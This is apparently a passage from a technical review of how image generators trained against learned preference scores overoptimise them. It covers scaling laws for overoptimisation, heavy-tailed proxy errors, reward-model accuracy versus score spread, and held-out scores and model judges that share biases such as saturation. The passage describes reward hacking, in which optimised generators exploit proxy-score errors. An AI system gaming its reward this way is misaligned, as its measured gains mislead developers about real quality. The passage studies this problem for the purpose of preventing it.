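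Dubois and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They asked GPT-4 to compare answers using a single fixed prompt, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time. A separate human annotator agreed with the majority 66% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was almost as good a judge as a person. But when GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the final results, the win rate didn't fall as the reward rose. Best-of-1,024 also appeared much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people had preferred reinforcement learning.

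Dubois and colleagues think the explanation is GPT-4's consistency. A single human judgment differed from the majority of three about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Noisier choices train a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. The fall reappeared when they used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the choices at random. But noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with perfectly consistent choices. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model and so could only approximate it.

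A gold model also has flaws. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between people's recorded choices and what they really want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy score the same outputs too highly, the gold score will keep rising on outputs that people already dislike, and the measured peak will come too late.

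The general pattern carries over to people, since it appeared in human judgments on two separate text tasks, but the peak may fall at a different point. The fitted values of α and β come only from text, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training an image generator.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The best stopping point should also depend on how many human choices the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

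In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula in which the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. They derive it from a simplified model in which the true quality of every possible output is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over the base model can then be at most

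σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt.

The divergence K limits the possible gain, however good the proxy is. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations requires a divergence of at least s²/2 nats. A divergence of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most 4. This explains why gains at first grow with the square root of the divergence.

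M sets a limit because the data cover few outputs. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and since the qualities are independent, the data contain no information about any others. The generator can do no better than the best of the roughly 2pM covered outputs that suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and this distance grows very slowly with N.

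Under the simple version of the formula, a hundredfold increase in data, from 10,000 comparisons to a million, raises the ceiling by about 22% (√(log 10⁶ / log 10⁴) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22). Going from the roughly 584,000 examples in PickScore's training set to the 5 million votes behind Arena's model would raise it by only 8%. The newer votes may help more than that in practice, because they also cover newer generators, which the formula doesn't account for.

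Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence budget grow in proportion to log M, where M is the amount of data. A developer who sets a smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and one who sets a larger budget risks overoptimisation. A hundredfold increase in data adds only 4.6 to log M, so it justifies raising the budget by only a few nats.

The theory explains why gains reach a ceiling, but not why they fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that optimising an ideal proxy can achieve a gain close to the ceiling. An ideal proxy scores each output with the best estimate of its quality given the data, and optimising that score further can't lower the average true quality. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and their errors can produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

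To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen-based proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from Arena's users. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, tried best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score.

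When the gold model's choices contained no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With the smallest proxy, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M itself. The data clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence on whether the square root around log M is needed, although statistical tests favoured it for the two larger proxies.

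The researchers then added noise by drawing the choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. The R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96, and for the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The results changed little when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective.

Each fit uses only ten models and includes an added constant, so the measured peaks may not rise by exactly 22% when the data grow a hundredfold. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit of more comparisons can't be separated from that of more varied prompts. They didn't train a generator or ask people to judge the answers, and they name both as future work.

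### When the gains have to fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine whether a KL penalty can guarantee real gains from a flawed score. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and find that whether the guarantee holds depends on how common extreme errors are.

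A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that for every t > 0

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model (for example, if P(reward > x) = 1/x³ for large x), some generator achieves an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base model stays as close to 0 as you like. If true quality is light-tailed, as a bell curve is, this generator's outputs are on average no better than the base model's.

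Suppose the error follows the 1/x³ distribution. The base model produces an output with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A generator that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 tries, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the error followed a bell curve, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

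This result assumes that the reward depends only on the finished output, as the preference scores described here do. It holds whether or not errors are related to quality. It proves that such a generator exists, but not that training will find it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that overoptimisation doesn't always ruin the result. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

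Researchers measured the scores of two open reward models for text, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The two models' rewards therefore appear to be light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are light-tailed too.

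PickScore can't exceed about 99, so strictly speaking it can't be heavy-tailed. But ordinary images score around 22, so the bound still leaves room for very large errors.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the falls in gold score. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score falls because errors and quality are not independent. The features that inflate an output's score may also make the output worse, as extreme colour saturation does in images.

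Errors can also depend on quality in subtler ways. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores outputs exactly right if their quality is more than 1 standard deviation from average. For the rest, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the score is correct on average at every level of quality.

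If we keep only the outputs that score above 1, their average quality is 0.74. If we raise the threshold to 3, the average falls to 0.34, because most outputs with such high scores are mediocre ones whose scores are too high by chance. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly climbs towards 1 but never passes it. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their example as stated leads to 1.) Either way, an unbiased score with no extreme errors can still be overoptimised.

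The theorem by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, described earlier, depends only on the training data containing few examples of some outputs, not on the shape of the errors.

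## Does a more accurate preference model train a better generator?

Some results support the idea that a more accurate preference model trains a better generator, but this depends on how the developer uses the score and which outputs were used to measure accuracy. A developer choosing between two preference models will usually take the one that predicts people's choices better. This is a sensible default because a score that orders more pairs of images correctly should push the generator in the right direction more often.

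To vary how many votes their preference model had learned from, Ban and colleagues saved copies of it at several points in its training. They used each copy as the preference reward for training FLUX.2-dev, together with the checklist and the limit on unrequested additions. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained generator with the base model.

| Votes the preference model had learned from | Approximate number of updates | Generator's win rate against the base model |
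|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 5,500 | 64.2% |

The win rate has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the rise from 10,000 to 100,000 votes is clear, but the next step shows no real change. The last three points took eleven times as many votes and may partly be luck, since Ban and colleagues trained only one generator per copy of the preference model. The first step is large because the preference model processed about 1,000 votes per update, so the earliest copy had made only about ten updates and had barely begun to learn. Ban and colleagues don't report how accurately the four copies predicted people's choices, so the experiment links the generator's quality to the amount of training data and only indirectly to accuracy.

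PickScore was trained on about as many examples as the third copy, but its network is much smaller and its training images are much older. Still, with the same recipe and the same judge, the generator trained with PickScore did only three points worse. By GPT-5.4's judgments, it even did better against the base model than the generator trained with the finished Arena model.

The human evidence comes from *HPSv3++*, which trained Qwen-Image twice with the same Flow-GRPO settings, once with HPSv3 as the reward and once with HPSv3++. The HPSv3++ model is more accurate on that generator's images. Twelve annotators compared the results on 100 prompts, choosing the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall quality. They preferred the HPSv3++ version's image in 77.5% of comparisons.

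That is a large margin, but the training settings probably widened it. The project trained Qwen-Image aggressively, with a clipping limit ten times as high as for FLUX.1-dev. It reports that aggressive settings make reward hacking more likely with either score, and that the visible differences between the two versions shrank under gentler settings. The study may therefore show mainly that HPSv3++ withstands aggressive optimisation better. The annotators also didn't compare either version with the base model.

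Automatic scores from the same project were mixed. After 500 steps of training FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval score had fallen from 0.870 to 0.825 with HPSv3 but risen to 0.903 with HPSv3++. The CLIP score fell with both, and fell further with HPSv3++.

Accuracy is most closely linked to better outputs in best-of-n. Hu and colleagues' judges picked better outputs when they had higher benchmark accuracy. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that did better on the benchmark also picked better solutions to programming and mathematics problems from a language model's candidates. This makes sense because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no other preference model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too.

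### Same ranking, different speed

Suppose a generator answers the prompt "a red bicycle" with a sharp picture half the time and a blurry one half the time. Very rarely, it produces pure noise. Two preference models score these images on the same scale, from −1 to 1:

| Image | Share of the generator's output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bicycle | About 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Blurry bicycle | About 50% | 0 | 0.98 |
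| Pure noise | Almost never | −1 | −1 |

Both models rank the images correctly, so both are 100% accurate. Best-of-2 with either model returns a sharp picture about 75% of the time. But model B uses almost its whole range of scores to separate bicycles from noise, which the generator hardly ever makes, and leaves a gap of only 0.02 between the two common images.

A policy gradient raises the probability of sharp pictures in proportion to

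p(1 − p) · Δ

where p is their current probability and Δ is the gap between the two scores. At the start this is 0.25 for model A and 0.005 for model B. Without a KL penalty, training on model B therefore takes 50 times as long to reach the same share of sharp pictures.

A KL penalty also changes where training ends. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a sharp picture by exp(Δ/β), which is about 22,000 for model A and 1.2 for model B. Nearly every picture is therefore sharp with model A, but only 55% are sharp with model B, even after unlimited training.

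Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the slowdown. The quantity they use is the variance of the scores over the outputs that the generator makes for a prompt, which is 0.25 for model A and 0.0001 for model B. They show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

1 / (average variance)^(1/3)

This holds for improvement in both the true reward and the proxy. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model scores one very good output much higher than everything else. With 100 possible outputs, the inaccurate model in their construction orders at most 2% of pairs correctly.

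Multiplying all of model B's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But in real training, the developer estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, which has a similar effect and can also amplify noise. The theorems concern training without this division. DiffusionNFT can instead divide by the spread across all prompts, so a prompt whose images get nearly equal scores still changes the generator very little.

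To test the argument, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so no people judged the answers. One proxy was ArmoRM itself with the gaps between its scores shrunk but their order unchanged. This proxy was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than proxies that ordered only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. During the first few passes through the data, some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly did, because their scores were more spread out.

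After one training pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the preference model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model whose scores were compressed into a narrow range. They note that other sets of models can give a different result.

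Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate proxies also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. Widely spread scores can't make up for wrong rankings. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested on several language models, the one with the most spread-out scores produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the gain didn't carry over to the true reward.

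### Which measures predicted human votes?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this question with human votes. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They scored the answers with nine preference models and built a separate set of training pairs from each model's scores. In each pair, the chosen answer had the highest score and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking. They then trained a copy of the language model on each set by direct preference optimisation and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a public site for blind comparisons. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unaltered models.

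The table compares the resulting Arena scores with two measures taken beforehand on about 16,000 separate human votes: the preference model's accuracy on single pairs, and the rank correlation between its ordering of 20 well-known language models and people's ordering. The original language model had an Arena score of 1178.

| Preference model | Accuracy on single pairs | Correlation in ranking 20 language models | Arena score after training |
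|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The choice of preference model made a moderate difference. The best copy scored 38 points above the original, so users would choose its answer over the original's about 55% of the time. The four lowest-scoring copies were no better than the original, and one of them was trained with by far the largest preference model in the test.

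Frick and colleagues found that, among the measures taken on human votes, accuracy on single pairs best predicted the final scores. How well a preference model ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models best but was the least accurate on single pairs, and the language model trained with it scored slightly lower than before training. This result is a reason for caution in image research too, where developers often cite how well a score ranks generators.

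A preference model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the human result better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones was also informative, especially in mathematics. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the human result. However, the researchers had picked models that did well on it, and a benchmark can easily appear useless within such a narrow group.

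The evidence that a more accurate preference model trains a better generator is weaker than it first appears. In the table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the final Arena score, but with nine models, the plausible range is about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation drops to 0.28. Some of the same researchers had developed these two models, which support the finding most strongly.

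A model can also predict votes through a crude habit, such as favouring longer answers. A baseline that did this predicted 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine preference models predicted. One of those three, OffsetBias, still improved the language model by 22 points. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues treated as the true reward, agreed with only 60.6% of the votes, so their experiments provide little evidence of how much people would have liked the answers.

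The two studies don't contradict each other. Frick and colleagues built their training pairs from only the order of the scores. Models A and B in the bicycle example would have produced identical pairs, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of the spread of the scores. They also used answers generated before training, and they caution that reinforcement learning on fresh answers may need different properties from a preference model.

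### What a preference model needs besides accuracy

An accuracy figure is useful only if it comes from outputs like those the preference model will score while training the generator. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained entirely on other language models' answers was 76.2% accurate on such answers, but only 58.7% accurate on answers from the language model it was meant to improve. A reward model trained on that language model's own answers was 63.0% accurate on other models' answers and 66.0% accurate on answers from that language model. The first reward model would have scored higher on a benchmark built from other models' answers, yet reward models of that kind were poor at improving the language model and tended to cause reward hacking.

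*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar failure in larger language models. Some reward models that didn't match the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but fell behind when used for reinforcement learning with PPO. Among six reward models that did match, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, while results after PPO varied by less than three points and didn't follow the same order. The PPO results come from automatic tests, so they measure performance on set tasks, not how much people like the answers.

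A preference model also needs to stay accurate when the data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on existing preference labels, used them to label more pairs, and trained larger models on those new labels. They then tested the larger models on the same dataset and on others meant to capture the same quality (helpfulness or harmlessness).

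With the simplest training method, the larger models' average accuracy on the familiar dataset was within about a point of the ceiling set by same-size models trained on the original labels. On new datasets, the shortfall was 6.4 points. The small models' labels accounted for only about 1.2 of that. The rest remained even when the larger models were trained on the original labels, so it came from the change of dataset.

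Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall on new datasets to 5.5 points by penalising changes to the network's internal representations of the answers, which preserves more of what the network learned before preference training. Even so, one of their models beat its small teacher by 0.3 points on its own dataset and 4.7 on a second, but did 2.6 points worse on a third. They tested selection from four candidates but did not train a generator, so the effect on training is an inference. The inference is reasonable because optimisation also changes the data, moving the generator's outputs away from those the preference model was trained on.

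Which properties of a preference model matter most therefore depends on how it is used. For best-of-n, it needs to rank the generator's own outputs correctly, especially the best ones, and the spread of its scores is irrelevant. For reinforcement learning, it also needs to give clearly different scores to the outputs that the generator commonly makes. For long training runs, it needs to stay accurate as those outputs change, with no weak category for the generator to exploit. The evidence for these further requirements comes mostly from language models, and only Frick and colleagues' study had people judge the results.

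The spread of a preference model's scores and its accuracy on a generator's outputs both depend on the generator as well as the preference model. Razin and colleagues found that different language models improved most with different reward models, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best preference model for every generator. Before a long training run, a developer could score several images per prompt from the generator and ask people to compare some pairs. This would measure both spread and accuracy directly, but only for the generator before training.

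## Can another preference score stand in for human judges?

Human tests are slow and expensive, so many papers train a generator on one preference score and report gains on others as evidence that the images improved. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward for evaluation, on the grounds that scores trained on human judgments match people's preferences better than the CLIP score or an aesthetic predictor. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for this purpose in 2023, based on how well it ranked existing generators, none of which had been trained on PickScore.

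For an optimised generator, the inference depends on how the errors of the two scores are related. Take the earlier model, in which a score equals an image's true quality plus an unrelated error and both follow bell curves. With variance Q for quality and E for error, the share of a gain in the optimised score that is real is Q / (Q + E). Suppose a held-out score has the same error variance, and its errors have a correlation of ρ with those of the optimised score. Selecting images that raise the optimised score by g points on average then raises the held-out score by

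g · (Q + ρE) / (Q + E)

If Q and E are equal and the optimised score rises by 2 points, quality rises by 1 point. If the two scores' errors are unrelated, the held-out score also rises by 1 point, matching the real gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the held-out score rises by 1.6 points, and more than a third of that rise is error. Heavy optimisation can make the held-out score even more misleading, because it can produce features that raise both scores while making the image worse.

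### Raising scores with the guidance scale

*Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates such an error using the guidance scale, a setting that anyone can change. The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate "An astronaut riding a horse" at four scales. HPSv2 rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the image became oversaturated and developed artefacts. If HPSv2's scale factor is about 100, the total rise corresponds to a predicted 76% chance that a person would choose the last image over the first.

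HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP scores all tended to rise as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor did not show this trend. Stronger guidance changes colour but also makes images follow the prompt more closely, so the researchers tested colour separately by changing the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 and ImageReward each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20.

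This bias matters for research on sampling methods, which change how a generator makes images without retraining it. Such a method may raise scores merely because it strengthens guidance. To check, the researchers calculated an effective guidance scale for each method. Ordinary guidance combines a prediction without the prompt, e₀, and one with it, e₁, into

e₀ + ω(e₁ − e₀)

where ω is the guidance scale. If another method produces the prediction e* instead, its effective scale at that step is

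ω_eff = (e* − e₀)·(e₁ − e₀) / ‖e₁ − e₀‖²

The effective scale measures how far the method moves the prediction in the direction of ordinary guidance. If e* differs from e₀ by 8 times (e₁ − e₀) plus a component at right angles to it, the effective scale is 8, whatever the nominal setting. The researchers averaged the effective scale over all steps, then compared each method with ordinary guidance at the same effective scale.

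They tested seven published methods and one of their own, TDG. The table shows results on 3,200 prompts. A method wins when its image scores higher than the one from ordinary guidance. The last column averages the win rates from HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, the CLIP score and the aesthetic predictor.

| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2 win rate against scale 5.5 | HPSv2 win rate against matched scale | Average win rate against matched scale |
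|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 51% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% |

On HPSv2, five of the eight methods lost about half or more of their lead over an even split. SEG and PAG kept most of theirs, as expected, because their effective scales were barely above 5.5. Z-Sampling still won clearly after matching, so it does something that stronger guidance alone does not.

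The researchers built TDG to show how easily a method can look good. It blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens, makes a third prediction from the weakened prompt, and steers the image away from that prediction too. They searched for the settings with the highest HPSv2 win rate against ordinary guidance. TDG won 67% of comparisons with ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5, but its advantage disappeared at the matched scale.

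A biased score can also hide an improvement. APG was designed to prevent oversaturation at high guidance scales, but HPSv2 scored its images higher than ordinary ones only 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the scores' bias toward saturated colour. They didn't ask people to judge the images, so we don't know whether people would prefer APG's.

The lack of human judges also limits the broader conclusion. Part of the gain from stronger guidance is probably real. On GenEval, which checks for requested objects, ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at the higher scales used for matching. But on another benchmark, a measure of diversity fell from 0.440 to 0.404 as the scale rose from 5.5 to 10. Preference scores can't reflect that loss because they are computed separately for each image.

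Newer scores still have this problem. When measured by HPSv3, TDG's win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts fell from 59% to 49% after matching, and SAG's fell from 66% to 56%. PickScore may also be affected, despite its flat trend. Its win rate for CFG++ on the 3,200 prompts fell from 51% to 43% after matching, and *Guidance Matters* lists it among the affected scores in its discussion.

### A real preference taken too far

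The bias may arise because Pick-a-Pic's users really do prefer images made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3. If the data contain few images made at 15 or 20, the preference model doesn't learn where that preference ends, so it may keep giving higher scores to the look of strong guidance after people have stopped liking it.

This is an inference, and the evidence doesn't fully fit it. HPSv2 learned from a collection of choices other than Pick-a-Pic, while PickScore, which learned from Pick-a-Pic, showed no steady rise between guidance scales of 5.5 and 20. PickScore may have learned where the preference levels off because Kirstain and colleagues deliberately varied the guidance scale when they generated images for their application. A direct test would ask people to compare images at many scales and check where each score stops matching their preferences.

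### Scores that make the same mistakes

When scores share blind spots because of a common encoder or similar training data, those blind spots can distort evaluation as well as training. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. The researchers made 16 versions of each picture, used one of nine public scores to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. They then rated the trained generators with all nine scores and with GPT-4, which judged aesthetic quality, coherence and fit to the prompt.

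The table shows average ratings on one benchmark for the generator BrushNet. The scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Judge | Before training | Trained on HPSv2's choices | Trained on PickScore's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| ImageReward | −1.30 | 0.13 | −1.36 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 5.50 | 5.45 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
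| GPT-4 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.6 |

GPT-4 rated the generator trained with PickScore higher than the one trained with HPSv2, and UnifiedReward did too, by a small margin. The first three rows alone would suggest that HPSv2 was the better choice for training. When the researchers trained BrushNet on more of HPSv2's choices, the scores they tracked improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell in the later stages.

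The researchers concluded from sample images that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, vivid colour and busy compositions, while PickScore gives higher scores to dimmer and simpler pictures. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so training on HPSv2 exaggerated these qualities too much. A second generator, FLUX.1 Fill, made plainer pictures, and for that one GPT-4 agreed with the scores that training on HPSv2 had worked well. The same bias can therefore help one generator and harm another. The researchers acknowledge that treating GPT-4 as an ideal judge is an untested assumption. They ran a blind study with 30 volunteers, but it tested generators trained on a combination of all the scores, so it did not resolve the disagreement over HPSv2 and PickScore.

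Preference scores can share errors even when they are built on different encoders. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* describes an experiment that edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 portraits. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another preference score. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model instead of CLIP, so the shared error probably comes from the human choices used to train the scores. ImageReward was less affected, at 0.30, and neither the original CLIP nor the aesthetic predictor showed the same pattern.

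Preference scores can mislead even when they all agree. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, drew an attractive face with visible artefacts, and GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, drew an unattractive one on request. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher.

Agreement between preference scores needs careful interpretation. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from its prompt and starting noise, then used them to choose the most promising of 100 starting noises before generating an image. Images generated from the most successful network's choices scored higher than ordinary images on HPSv2 for 58 of 100 prompts, on HPSv3 for 61, on PickScore for 56 and on ImageReward for 43. Kim and Mills concluded that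 HPSv2 and PickScore are better targets than ImageReward because gains on them carry over to other scores more often.

Agreement between preference scores doesn't establish that people would prefer the image. HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore all favoured the chosen image on 34 prompts, compared with about 20 expected if their verdicts were unrelated. The extra agreement could come from real quality or from shared bias, and we can't tell which from these data. The standard error on each count is about 5, so ImageReward's count of 43 is compatible with no effect. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", ImageReward gave its lowest score to an image with four dogs, and PickScore gave its highest to an image with three.

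A held-out score can also fall even when people prefer the new model. Li and colleagues' generator, trained on coloured shapes, scored slightly lower than its base model on HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic predictor, but people clearly preferred it.

### What model judges add

A general-purpose model can answer specific questions that an overall preference score combines into one number, such as whether a sign has the right words on it. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports that Gemini 3 Flash matched a human annotator's answers to 93% of 1,810 yes-or-no questions about 100 images. Such checks can reveal losses that don't show up in the training score. When the project trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, the model's HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of the prompts' requirements that its images met fell by about 14%, as judged by a Qwen model.

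Model judges' overall verdicts are less dependable. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in the same project, the combined recipe had almost the same win rate against the ImageReward version (77.5%) as against the HPSv3 version (77.3%), although human voters had found the ImageReward version much the worse of the two.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from each judge, average accuracy across several kinds of task rose by only about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for the Qwen3-VL models. Most of the judges' errors are therefore consistent, so using many prompts won't average them out. Verdicts can also depend on how the images are presented. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports that adding a worse image to a set can change which image a multimodal judge ranks first. Showing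 the judge two images at a time avoids this problem, and showing each pair in both orders reduces the effect of position.

Two judge models can also give opposite results on whether training helped. Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram-4 on a preference score, a checklist and a reward for legible text. When the score came from Arena's preference model, the trained model won 40.1% of comparisons with the base model as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 57.9% as judged by GPT-5.4. With 1,000 prompts, that 18-point gap is much too large to be sampling error. When the score came from PickScore, the trained model won 52.4% with Gemini as judge and 45.1% with GPT-5.4, so which recipe beat the base model depended on the judge.

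### Choosing and reporting with the same judge

Reporting the best of several saved versions inflates the win rate when the same judge is used both to choose the version and to measure its win rate. Suppose five versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a margin of error of 2.5 points, as in Ban and colleagues' experiments on FLUX.2-dev. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five measurements will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller because all five versions share the same prompts and base images.

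New prompts remove this element of luck but not the effect of the judge's preferences. If Gemini tends to favour a certain kind of lighting, using it to choose versions selects for generators that produce that lighting, and they will have the same advantage on new prompts. A different judge is a better check, provided it played no part in the choice. Ban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way, and its judgements were often less favourable than Gemini's. Even apart from the choice of version, Gemini was not an independent judge, because Gemini models had written the checklists and labelled the prompts used in training.

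### What a convincing test needs

The strongest evidence of human preference comes from people who compare pairs of images without knowing which generator made them. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes large public votes of this kind as the closest available measure of user satisfaction, but too slow to guide everyday development. Scores and model judges are still useful during development, with human votes reserved for the final claim that people prefer the result.

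A basic human test can be small. *SCALE* (2026), which presents a method for generating images without guidance, had 20 participants each compare 15 pairs. The study hid which method had made each image, randomised which image appeared on the left, and allowed ties. If its 300 votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, but it is somewhat larger because each person voted 15 times. A test this size can detect a win rate of 60%, but can't distinguish 53% from an even split. Ignoring ties, a test needs nearly 800 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

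Using the same guidance scale for the base model and the trained generator may not make the comparison fair, because training can build the look of stronger guidance into the weights. A fairer test would try the base model at several scales, choose the best one on separate prompts, and compare the trained generator with the base model at that scale. If the trained generator's advantage disappears, the developer could have obtained the same result without training.

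A margin of error for the votes doesn't account for chance in the training itself, which takes repeated runs or a control to measure. *Follow-Your-Preference* includes a control, a copy of BrushNet trained on pairs whose winners were picked at random. On one benchmark, this random training raised the CLIP score from 27.34 to 27.63, and training on HPSv2's choices raised it to 27.68. Without the control, the rise to 27.68 would look like evidence that training on HPSv2's choices had made the generator better at following prompts.

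## Do recorded preferences capture what people want?

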